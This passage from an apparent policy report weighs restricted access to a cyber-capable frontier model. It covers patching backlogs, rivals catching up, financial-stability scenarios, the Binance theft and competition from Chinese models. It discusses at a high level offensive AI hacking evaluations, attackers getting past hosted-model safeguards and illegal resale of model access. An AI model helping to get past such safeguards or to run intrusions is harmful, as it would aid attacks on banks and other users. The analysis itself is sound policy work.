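Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview may help defenders most by checking suspected flaws. It raises fewer false alarms than earlier models and is better at judging which flaws are serious, partly because it can build an exploit to prove a flaw is real. This saves human experts time. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used it to find 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious, and considered its false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. That estimate covers OpenAI's models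 as well as Mythos Preview, so it is also some evidence of what OpenAI's models can do for defenders.

Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from Project Glasswing between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software up to October, according to The Hacker News. Anthropic and its partners have so far rated more than 33,000 of these as high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

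Outsiders can't check most of this. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing a flaw before users have the patch would help attackers. But a government could ask partners for their figures in confidence before relying on the totals.

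The open-source findings are easier to check, and in them the model overrated the severity of flaws. Garrity compared findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. An earlier check for Anthropic, mostly by outside security firms, confirmed 62.4% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. An assessor who has only the model's own ratings should probably reduce its count of serious flaws by about two-fifths.

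VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes the broader criticism that Anthropic's findings may be less useful to attackers than its warnings suggested. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, had tracked 442 published vulnerabilities that it could attribute to Anthropic, and knew of attacks on only two. This is weak evidence of low danger, because a flaw that defenders find, report privately and fix before anyone attacks also counts as unexploited. Anthropic also hasn't yet published most of its findings, so attackers may not know about them.

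### Why patching limits the benefit

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that follows its open-source findings from discovery to repair. On 2 November 2026 it showed:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
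| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review, so not every reported flaw passed through the earlier stages. By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, or less than 2% of all candidates. In May, they had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14%. Anthropic expected many more patches to follow because most reports were less than 90 days old, and maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Nearly six months later, the share was about the same, though the November figure includes less serious flaws.

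VulnCheck points out that Anthropic's detailed ledger lists only 217 findings as fixed. Anthropic says some maintainers ship a fix without publishing an advisory, which may explain part of the gap. By either count, most of the reported flaws remain open.

Patching is also slow compared with discovery. Garrity reported 421 patches on the same dashboard in September, so maintainers added 208 in about eight weeks, or 26 a week. Over the same period, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates. At 26 patches a week, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the roughly 4,460 flaws that had been reported to them but not yet fixed. The pace may well rise, since many of those reports were recent, but it would have to more than triple to clear the backlog within a year.

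Much of the delay comes from work people still do. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer then has to design a patch that doesn't break anything else. This takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

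Skipping the outside review speeds up reporting but shifts that work to the maintainers. VulnCheck found that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner and confirmed six as low-severity flaws. The other nine were still pending.

Companies patch their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. Anthropic reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November from all of Anthropic's findings. If a government wants fewer unpatched flaws, paying for maintainers' time could help more than giving a stronger model to another group of partners. Anthropic said in June that it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting patches installed.

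A patch only helps once users install it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. By November the surge had begun. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes NCSC head Richard Horne as saying that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. A hospital or local council that tests each update before installing it will struggle to keep up with that pace.

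Finding more flaws can even leave organisations that patch slowly worse off for a while. Attackers can learn from a published patch that a flaw exists and roughly where it is, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Mythos Preview improved most clearly at turning known flaws into working exploits. If attackers get a similar model while many systems are still unpatched, they can use each published fix to find a flaw to exploit. Anthropic acknowledges that this period of fast discovery and slow patching brings new risks.

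The most useful measure of the benefit is therefore how many flaws are fixed on users' machines before attackers have an equal capability. Neither Anthropic's dashboard nor its partner survey measures this, because neither tracks whether fixes are installed.

### How soon others catch up

On 30 April 2026, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview and that anyone could already use GPT-5.5.

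However, the comparison was with the weaker, early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, the same as that checkpoint, while the later version completed it in six. With so few attempts, that difference could be chance, but the later version is also ahead on Epoch AI's larger set of benchmarks.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how long other developers would take to match Mythos Preview. If it was seven months ahead of trend in April, a model on trend would match it around November 2026, with a confidence interval from July 2026 to May 2027. A developer that stayed three months ahead of trend, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.5, would match it around August 2026.

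Anthropic's own models suggest a similar speed, as a generally available model appears to have overtaken a restricted one in about four months. In June, the restricted model, Mythos 5, completed 36.7% of runs on CyScenarioBench, a test of carrying out attacks from start to finish. In October, the generally available Opus 5.5 completed 34 of 50 tasks (68%) on a test of the same name, though the two set-ups may differ.

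In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra also beat AISI's hardest range, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). AISI had said in the spring that undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and that it would build harder ones. The new range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, according to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Digital Journal, 2026). The designers of the earlier ranges had arranged flaws into a path for the model to discover. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that the new range had no planted flaw, and *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* (fromIT) reports that one of the models broke in on every run.

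The NCSC responded to the result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to fromIT's summary of the advice, organisations should assume that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is out of date. Governments should likewise expect their analyses of restricted models to go out of date. An assessor who judged in April that Mythos Preview added a great deal to what attackers could do would have to redo the estimate by December, when GPT-6.2 Astra was already on public sale.

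A rival's hosted model ends defenders' head start only if attackers can get past its safeguards. The default version of GPT-5.5 refuses to write exploits, so its general release in April did not show what would happen if everyone had a model that would write them. Some sceptics still took the absence of a cyber catastrophe after the release as evidence that the fears about Mythos Preview were exaggerated.

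The release of an open-weight model of equal ability would test that. The lag of open models in hacking is much less certain than that of rival hosted models. AISLE's result suggests the lag is short for recognising flaws, but Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in exploiting them. If AISI's February trend held, an open model nine months behind the frontier could handle attacks about a quarter as long as those the best hosted model could. The open model would still reach the frontier's April 2026 level by about January 2027, however far the frontier had moved by then.

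### The case for a head start

In 2025, before Mythos Preview, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argued for "differential access", in which developers deliberately give defenders more or earlier access to AI cyber capabilities than attackers get. It proposed promoting the least risky tools widely, controlling access to riskier ones and denying the most dangerous by default, while looking for ways to help legitimate defenders. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Project Glasswing as an example of differential access and urges policymakers to treat Mythos Preview as a national security risk.

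Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, made a related argument in 2025. The first developer to reach a capability pays a great deal for it, but the cost then falls quickly and others follow, so trying to stop the spread permanently is likely to fail. Toner calls the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer" and argues that society should use it to prepare.

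These arguments are only about the benefit of giving defenders the capability first, on the assumption that attackers will eventually have it too. If Mozilla fixes 271 flaws before criminals can search Firefox with a similar model, the criminals will have fewer to find, and everyone who updates the browser benefits.

A head start for defenders helps only if attackers would have found many of the same flaws. If a program has thousands of flaws and each searcher finds different ones, fixing the defenders' finds leaves attackers with almost as many as before. VulnCheck's count of duplicate findings can help show how much searchers overlap, although VulnCheck presents it as a failure. By November, Anthropic's ledger marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates, more than a fifth of its public entries. Some may repeat Anthropic's own reports. But if other people independently found many of these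 flaws, searchers do tend to find the same ones, and a head start is more useful.

### The objections

Critics object that restriction protects only the organisations given access. But when the makers of browsers, operating systems and common libraries have access, one patch can protect millions of users who don't. The objection is much stronger for software that an outside organisation wrote for itself, or systems it set up badly. No partner is looking for those problems, and the organisation can't use the restricted model to find them. It can use generally available models, which Anthropic says already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

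The other common objection is that the capability spreads anyway. That is true, and Toner's argument already assumes it, so the disagreement is about whether defenders can do enough in the time they have. Schneier's complaint that almost nothing had been patched is a stronger objection to her argument than how quickly OpenAI caught up. A seven-month buffer would be plenty for a company that fixes its own code in weeks, but open-source maintainers working at their autumn pace would get through only a small part of their backlog in that time.

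Restricting access also weakens defence, because defenders outside the programme go without the best tool while the restriction lasts. The harm is greatest for organisations that could quickly fix the vulnerabilities they found, and small for those that already have more reports than they can handle.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents. The attackers used software that lets AI agents run an intrusion with little supervision, much of it written for security professionals who test systems with permission. They combined it with cheap open models or with access to hosted models from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one such tool against the European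 Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

The rise supports the critics on one point. Five months after Glasswing began, attackers were getting useful help from models that nobody could withdraw, and restricting Mythos Preview did nothing to stop them. Illegal reselling is different, because a developer can close the accounts that supply it. Reselling also shows that a developer can control who uses a hosted model only as well as it checks its customers.

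But these were not the attacks that restriction was meant to prevent. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no capability they would otherwise lack. The agents were faster, cheaper and more persistent than people. In minutes, they found weaknesses such as a forgotten password key or an unprotected connection, which might once have gone unnoticed for years. Earlier that month, officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. Both observations would make sense if attackers were mostly using old weaknesses.

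The attacks therefore don't show whether the head start worked. The absence of a wave of attacks on newly found flaws could mean that it did, or that such flaws were never as useful to criminals as Anthropic feared. To tell which, a government would need to know how many of the flaws that attackers exploit next year had first been found and fixed by Glasswing partners.

They do show that most victims' main problem wasn't the lack of a better model. The NCSC thinks that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that the tools are noisy enough to detect easily, at least for now. AISI's early cyber ranges had no penalty for noisy attacks, so a model that did well on them might still be detected by a company that monitors its alarms. Early access to a Mythos-class model would mostly have given an organisation without alarms a longer list of problems to fix.

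This makes the autumn rise a poor argument for either opening Mythos-class models to everyone or holding them back longer. It is a better argument for using any delay to make ordinary repairs, such as installing updates and blocking internet access to systems that don't need it. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. If he is right, organisations that can't make these repairs quickly will be most at risk during the next release, whether or not they are on a partner list.

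## Weighing financial stability

Banks run much of the same software as other companies and struggle with the same backlog of patches, but an access decision has to treat them separately because trouble at one bank can spread to others that nobody has attacked. Financial stability is the ability of the whole system to keep making payments, holding savings and lending when something goes wrong. Attackers who obtained a restricted model could threaten that stability, but so could a rush to fix the flaws that defenders find with it.

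### From a software flaw to a crisis

A Mythos-class model is one whose hacking skills are similar to those of Mythos Preview. If attackers used one to find a flaw in software that many banks share, the damage could spread like this:

1. The attackers break into several banks at once, or into a cloud company or software supplier that serves them. Banks that escaped may still disconnect from the supplier as a precaution.
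2. Payments slow down or stop. A bank that expects £5 billion from another bank in the morning may plan to use it for its own payments in the afternoon. If the money doesn't arrive, the bank has to borrow or hold back its own payments, and then the banks it owes have the same problem.
3. Nobody outside can tell which banks are merely offline and which have lost money or records, so lenders avoid all the banks they are unsure about.
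4. Depositors withdraw their money from banks they suspect. A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash or in assets it can sell quickly, so even a solvent bank can run out.
5. Banks short of cash sell assets and cut lending. Falling prices then weaken other institutions that hold the same assets.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) describes the early part of this route in its worst case. In that scenario, disruption spreads through payments, trading, and clearing and settlement (the steps that complete a trade after the parties agree on it). Confidence weakens, especially if the scale of the damage is hard to judge at the time.

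The run on deposits is less certain. Deposit insurance gives most savers little reason to withdraw, and a central bank can lend cash to a solvent bank. But a loan can't restore lost records of who owns what. An attack that destroys records could therefore do more harm to the system than one that steals money.

A crisis could also start without an attacker. Bailey (2026) told a parliamentary committee in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* that a surge of newly found flaws could become a systemic risk, because faster patching causes more errors and outages. Palo Alto Networks normally publishes fewer than five vulnerabilities in its monthly update, but in May it published 26. Suppose one patch in a thousand causes an outage. A bank that installs 100 patches a month would have an outage about every ten months. At 500 patches a month, it would have one every two months, and its suppliers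 would face the same increase.

Most cyber incidents harm only one firm and its customers. The harm becomes systemic when other firms can't take over the service, when the same flaw affects many firms at once, or when recovery takes longer than other firms can wait. A firm's size is only a rough guide to whether its failure would be systemic. If a large bank's mobile app fails for a day, its customers are annoyed, but if a little-known supplier that processes payments for fifty banks fails, payments could stop at all of them. The Bank of England is particularly concerned about smaller shared suppliers for this reason.

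### What financial authorities said in 2026

American officials reacted first. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted banks to know about the risks and take precautions. OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic’s Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks* reports that the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend, though his bank was already a Glasswing partner.

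The meeting was private, so five large banks heard the warning before their smaller competitors did. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* argues for a formal procedure for such briefings.

British authorities grew more worried over the year. On 22 April, an industry group convened by the Bank of England said the sector was "prepared", according to Bloomberg Government's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Three weeks later, the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warned that frontier models could already outperform a skilled human hacker while working faster and at lower cost. They asked firms to find and fix flaws more quickly, control access to their networks, manage supplier risks and prepare to recover from disruption. The FCA also suggested that firms consider automated defences fast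 enough to match AI-driven attacks.

In July, the Bank set out three scenarios. They differ in how fast the technology improves, how soon attackers get it and how well firms adapt:

- In the best case, defenders keep the backlog of unfixed flaws stable. Banks have to patch constantly and come to depend on a few AI companies.
- In the middle case, large firms adapt but some of their smaller suppliers don't, and a failure at one supplier disrupts several banks.
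- In the worst case, attackers get the capability quickly through a leak or an open-weight model, and the backlog rises sharply.

The Bank of England thinks restricting access will probably delay misuse but not prevent it, since open-weight models may lag the best closed ones by only four to eight months. But Bailey told the committee that some restriction was an important part of managing the risk. In November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to stability, partly because AI agents and open-weight models had improved.

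Surveys also show concern about cyber risk, although they measure opinion. In the first half of 2026, before the newest models appeared, 82% of respondents to a Bank survey named cyberattack among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that in a later survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of firms expected frontier AI's cyber skills to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The 88% figure would be more useful if it separated "moderate" from "high".

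On 7 July, the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to the chief executives of the banks it supervises to ask for action plans by 31 October, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026). Banks were to protect systems exposed to the internet first, including software from suppliers and open-source projects, and to replace ageing technology.

International bodies focused on what banks share across borders. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) worry more about faster and broader attacks that reach many firms through common suppliers than about new kinds of attack. Their note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, calls the risk "nonlinear", presumably because an attack on ten connected banks can do far more than ten times the damage of an attack on one.

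The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, consulted on twelve practices for using AI responsibly, including one on cyber risk. Its chair, Bailey, wrote to G20 finance officials in August that frontier AI could make attacks faster, cheaper and easier to repeat on a large scale, according to Slashdot's *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026).

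In Project Logos, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Bank of England are putting AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market to see how they behave together. An agent could disrupt a market through its trades without any skill at hacking, so a threshold based on cyber capabilities would not cover this risk.

### Which banks had access

Early access went mainly to large American banks. Aaj TV's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026) cites a Reuters report from May that large US banks with access to Mythos were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses. Insurance Journal (2026) reported the same month that Japan's three largest banks were likely to get access too.

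Eurozone banks had no access to the model in May. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, told them this was "not an excuse for inaction". The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, said the ECB was at a disadvantage in studying defences because it did not have the model either. According to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026), the restrictions still excluded eurozone banks in July, when the ECB set its deadline.

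The European Commission and finance ministers had asked Anthropic for access without success. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) reports that talks had stalled by 22 May and notes that the EU's law on digital resilience in finance gives supervisors no right to access such a tool. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to dozens of European organisations, according to CPO Magazine. AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to the early version of Mythos Preview, so European banks that could use GPT-5.5 were probably less far behind than the argument over Mythos suggests.

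British banks' access is less clear. In July the Bank of England started a forum for financial institutions with access to advanced models, so some UK firms had such access, but Business Quarter's account of the forum doesn't name the firms or the models.

The banks named in these reports are all large. In the US, the June executive order directed agencies to help community banks get security tools, two months after the Treasury told the biggest banks about Mythos.

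### Admitting a few banks or many

Giving access only to the largest banks protects the institutions whose failure would do the most harm to others. These banks also have more staff to fix the flaws they find. But fixing software that a large bank wrote for itself doesn't make any other bank safer. Small and foreign banks still have flaws in their own software, and some of them connect to the same payment systems as the large banks.

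Admitting everyone raises the chance of a leak. Suppose each partner has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an outsider use its account, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year among *n* partners is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 6% for 12 partners, 22% for 50 and 63% for 200. The true rate is unknown, and small banks may well have weaker controls than the first partners.

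Giving software suppliers access would partly solve this problem. The Bank of England notes that smaller firms may rely more on outside software and so have simpler systems of their own. A supplier that serves 300 small banks could search its product for vulnerabilities once and send every bank the same fix. Only one account with model access would need protecting, instead of 300. Each bank would still have to install the fix, and the Bank of England warns that many small firms lack the staff to keep up with fixes. Even so, a government concerned with stability should probably give important shared suppliers access before many larger banks.

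Anthropic could also help countries without access to Mythos by telling them about the flaws the model finds. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief FSB members on weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system's defences. But a list of unfixed flaws at banks would also be dangerous if attackers obtained it, and it goes out of date as the software changes.

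Wider access would also lead many banks to rely on the same few AI companies for their defence, a drawback the Bank of England mentions even in its best case. If a developer switched off a model, as Anthropic did in June, every bank that depends on it to find and check flaws would lose it on the same day.

### How much AI contributed to the Binance theft

Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) reports that hackers stole $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, an online exchange, on 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. A theft this large from a financial firm, with AI involved, looks like the kind of event that restricting models should prevent.

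Binance says its attackers prepared for months, using fake job interviews and a developer tool they had tampered with to get into engineers' computers. According to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), they then used one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the systems that control its wallets, which hold the keys to customers' cryptocurrency. Unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours.

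Deception and tampered software are old methods. The AI tool belonged to the victim, and the attackers found it useful because of what it could reach inside the company. Without it, they would still have controlled engineers' computers, but they might have taken longer to reach the wallets or failed to reach them. Binance's account therefore supports the claim that AI helped with one important step, but it gives no reason to think that holding back Mythos 5 would have stopped the theft.

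The theft matters for banks that receive restricted models because a bank that connects a model to its code and internal systems gives intruders another powerful account to take over. Whoever decides on access should consider this risk, even if the bank is trustworthy and the model never does anything it shouldn't.

The harm also stayed largely within one firm. Binance had replaced 98% of the affected assets by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that the company also rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials. Four weeks after the theft, the Bank of England still described the UK financial system as resilient. The tampered developer tool had the most potential to spread the harm. If engineers at several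 banks had installed it, the attackers could have had a way into all of them.

### How the cryptography statement could affect markets

Banks use cryptography to keep messages secret and to check that a payment instruction comes from the customer. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in their joint statement that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies said they would move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

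The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. This gave officials time to prepare before criminals knew there was anything to look for, but foreign banks would have had no reason to hurry. It also gave a small group information that could move prices, and an official or employee could have sold cryptocurrency before the announcement. There is no public evidence of such trading, but the risk grows with every person who gets an early warning.

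On 2 December, the US government called for faster migration and referred to the discoveries, three days before the companies explained them. Investors who read only the official call had to guess how bad the problem was. Two days before the US call, *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security* (Clancy, 2026) had reported a similar call from the Bank of England, focused on quantum computers. Separate warnings like these can make people suspect that each authority knows more than it is saying.

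The companies also restricted access to the research and withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries, according to *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明*, a report by 吕 (2026) for the Chinese outlet Yicai. Publishing the methods could have helped attackers, but investors who can't tell which assets are exposed may sell any that might be.

If the weaknesses affected digital signatures, Bitcoin would be especially exposed. Whoever can produce a valid signature can spend the coins, and no bank can reverse a forged payment. Replacing the signature method also requires agreement across the network. A bank can change its own systems, freeze accounts and correct its records, so the same weakness would threaten its customers' deposits less directly.

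Announcing the finding also revealed to rival laboratories and hostile states that the weaknesses exist and that AI can find them. The companies noted that American labs are not the only research labs. The announcement put pressure on banks to migrate quickly, but the Bank of England had warned in July that migration is complex and can disrupt services if firms leave it too late. A rushed migration could itself cause an outage.

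The statement's reassurance may have limited the alarm. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read it as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent. The statement named what was safe, which gave banks information they could act on without helping attackers. A government that delays a model because of a similar finding should plan the announcement with central banks beforehand, since an unexplained delay could cause the same speculation.

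### What a financial authority can add to an access decision

Hacking tests measure what a model can do to a computer network. A central bank or banking supervisor can estimate what would happen to payments and savings afterwards, using indicators like these:

| Indicator | What it could change |
|---|---|
| Value of payments that depend on each supplier or program | Which suppliers to admit first |
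| Number of serious unfixed flaws at banks and suppliers, and its trend | A rising number favours paying for repairs and delaying wider release |
| Time banks need to test and install a patch, by size of bank | How much protection small banks would get from a delay |
| Outages that follow patches | Frequent outages favour spreading disclosures over a longer period |
| Time needed to restore payments after losing a system completely | Slow recovery makes a mistaken expansion more costly |
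| Share of banks with a comparable model, directly or through a supplier | Whether to admit more small or foreign banks |
| Share of critical systems on older cryptography | How tightly to limit a model that can find cryptographic weaknesses |

Supervisors already collect some of this information. The ECB asked for action plans by the end of October, and a British industry group ran an exercise that month on the failure of a global cloud provider. The Bank of England scheduled an exercise for December on how authorities would respond to several simultaneous AI-related incidents. Its full stress test with a frontier AI scenario is not due until 2027.

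An authority can't wait until a developer submits a model to start gathering such data, because the American review lasts 30 days at most. It would need to keep the figures up to date and supply them as totals, because supervisors can't publish what they know about individual firms, as Bailey told the committee. It would also need to count customers, not just the value of payments. An outage at the only bank in a rural town would barely change the national value of payments, but the bank's customers might be unable to buy food.

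## Weighing competitiveness and the cost of being left out

Competitiveness is a common argument for releasing a restricted model sooner. The word covers competition between countries, between AI developers, between early and late users of a model, and between large and small firms. The same decision can help a party in one of these contests and hurt it in another.

### Four kinds of competition

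Countries compete to build the best AI, sell it abroad and use it to make their own industries more productive. Developers compete for customers, whose payments fund the next model. Users compete with others in their trade, so a security company that had Mythos Preview in April had an advantage over one that had to wait. Large firms are more likely than small ones to get early access, and they can more easily afford a government review.

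| Competition between | Expanding access | Limiting access | Delaying access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | The home country gains export sales, but foreign rivals can copy the model's answers | Home users gain an edge if foreigners are excluded; foreign developers gain the excluded customers | Foreign products get time to catch up with what is on sale, but copying starts later |
| Developers | The model's developer gains sales from its rivals | Rivals with less restricted models gain | Rivals that already have a similar model on sale gain |
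| Early and late users | Late users gain; early users lose their lead | Early users keep their lead for as long as the limit lasts | Early users gain until the delay ends |
| Large and small firms | Small firms gain if they can afford the model | Large firms gain, since developers mostly pick them as partners | Large firms gain if they are partners, and can wait more easily if they aren't |

When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, OpenAI could sell GPT-5.5 to customers who wanted similar skills. Anthropic may have lost sales, but the United States didn't, because both companies are American. When a developer warns about national competitiveness, the government should therefore ask whether customers would switch to a domestic or a foreign competitor.

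### Whether restrictions send customers to Chinese models

On 16 June, four days after the White House directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported that the decision might give a big boost to open models, including Chinese ones. Open-weight models appeal to customers who have just lost access, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. But the claim holds only if Chinese models are good enough to replace American ones and customers move to them because of the restrictions.

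Estimates of the capability gap in 2026 mostly run from four to nine months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models in April. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, roughly matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Epoch AI calculates an average lag of four months for open models since January.

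The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. DeepSeek V4 did worse on CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, than on the ones DeepSeek chose to report. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate.

An average lag also hides large differences between tasks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered 91.4% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, and Mythos Preview answered 92.9%. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on rewriting a program in another programming language, and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. A company could switch to GLM-5.2 for answering questions and lose little, but it would get noticeably worse results on long software jobs.

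Delaying an American model narrows the gap customers see between American and Chinese models, even if the gap between the laboratories stays the same. In July the evaluator Arena ranked Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 cost 40% less. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 arrived in June. If Fable 5 had been delayed until August, Kimi K3 would have launched while Anthropic's flagship was still Opus 4.8, which it beat on both text ranking and price.

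Chinese models are much cheaper per token than Fable, but this comparison overstates the saving because Fable is more capable. In July, Fortune (2026) gave the price of a million output tokens as $50 for Fable, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found that DeepSeek cost between 53% less and 41% more for the same tasks, depending on the test. DeepSeek's output price was $3.48 at the time, so it would compare more favourably at the July price.

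American companies have been adopting Chinese models quickly. ifeng's *扛不住了，从4.5%到46%，美企正在悄悄倒向中国AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, gives figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models. Chinese models accounted for 4.5% of the tokens that US companies used there in the first half of 2025. From 8 February 2026 their share exceeded 30% every week, and it peaked at 46%.

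Those figures measure tokens, so they overstate how much spending has shifted. OpenRouter's analysts said that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. If all other tokens went to models at American prices, a 46% share of tokens would be about 8% to 25% of spending. OpenRouter's users may also be unusually willing to switch models. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) found that open-weight models were still far from the norm in large companies, though many were experimenting with them.

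The main evidence against blaming the restrictions is that the share passed 30% four months before the June directive. Lindy, a start-up that moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June, said the change would save it millions of dollars. Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the directive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. The model's daily use on the platform Vercel grew about 27-fold in a week, but a cheap and capable new model would have attracted customers anyway. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists a model from Cohere, a Canadian company, among the open alternatives that businesses turned to, so not every lost customer went to China.

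The restrictions probably added to a shift that price had already started. Earlier access to a Mythos-class model would have made no difference to many of the customers involved. Airbnb, for example, uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb has little reason to pay Fable's price for that work.

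In a November report, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) similarly attributed adoption to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. They also found that the US has no open-weight alternative at a competitive price and performance. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their recommendations include an American open-weight initiative. A competitive American open-weight model would vie for Airbnb's business more directly than a faster release of Mythos would.

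Using Chinese models doesn't entirely remove the risk of losing access. The committees say that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. A company could keep running a version it had already downloaded, but might not get later ones.

### Whether wide access helps rivals copy a model

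The opposite worry is that open sales help foreign developers catch up. A rival can distil a model by training its own model on the original's answers. This saves the rival much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers, even though it never gets the weights.

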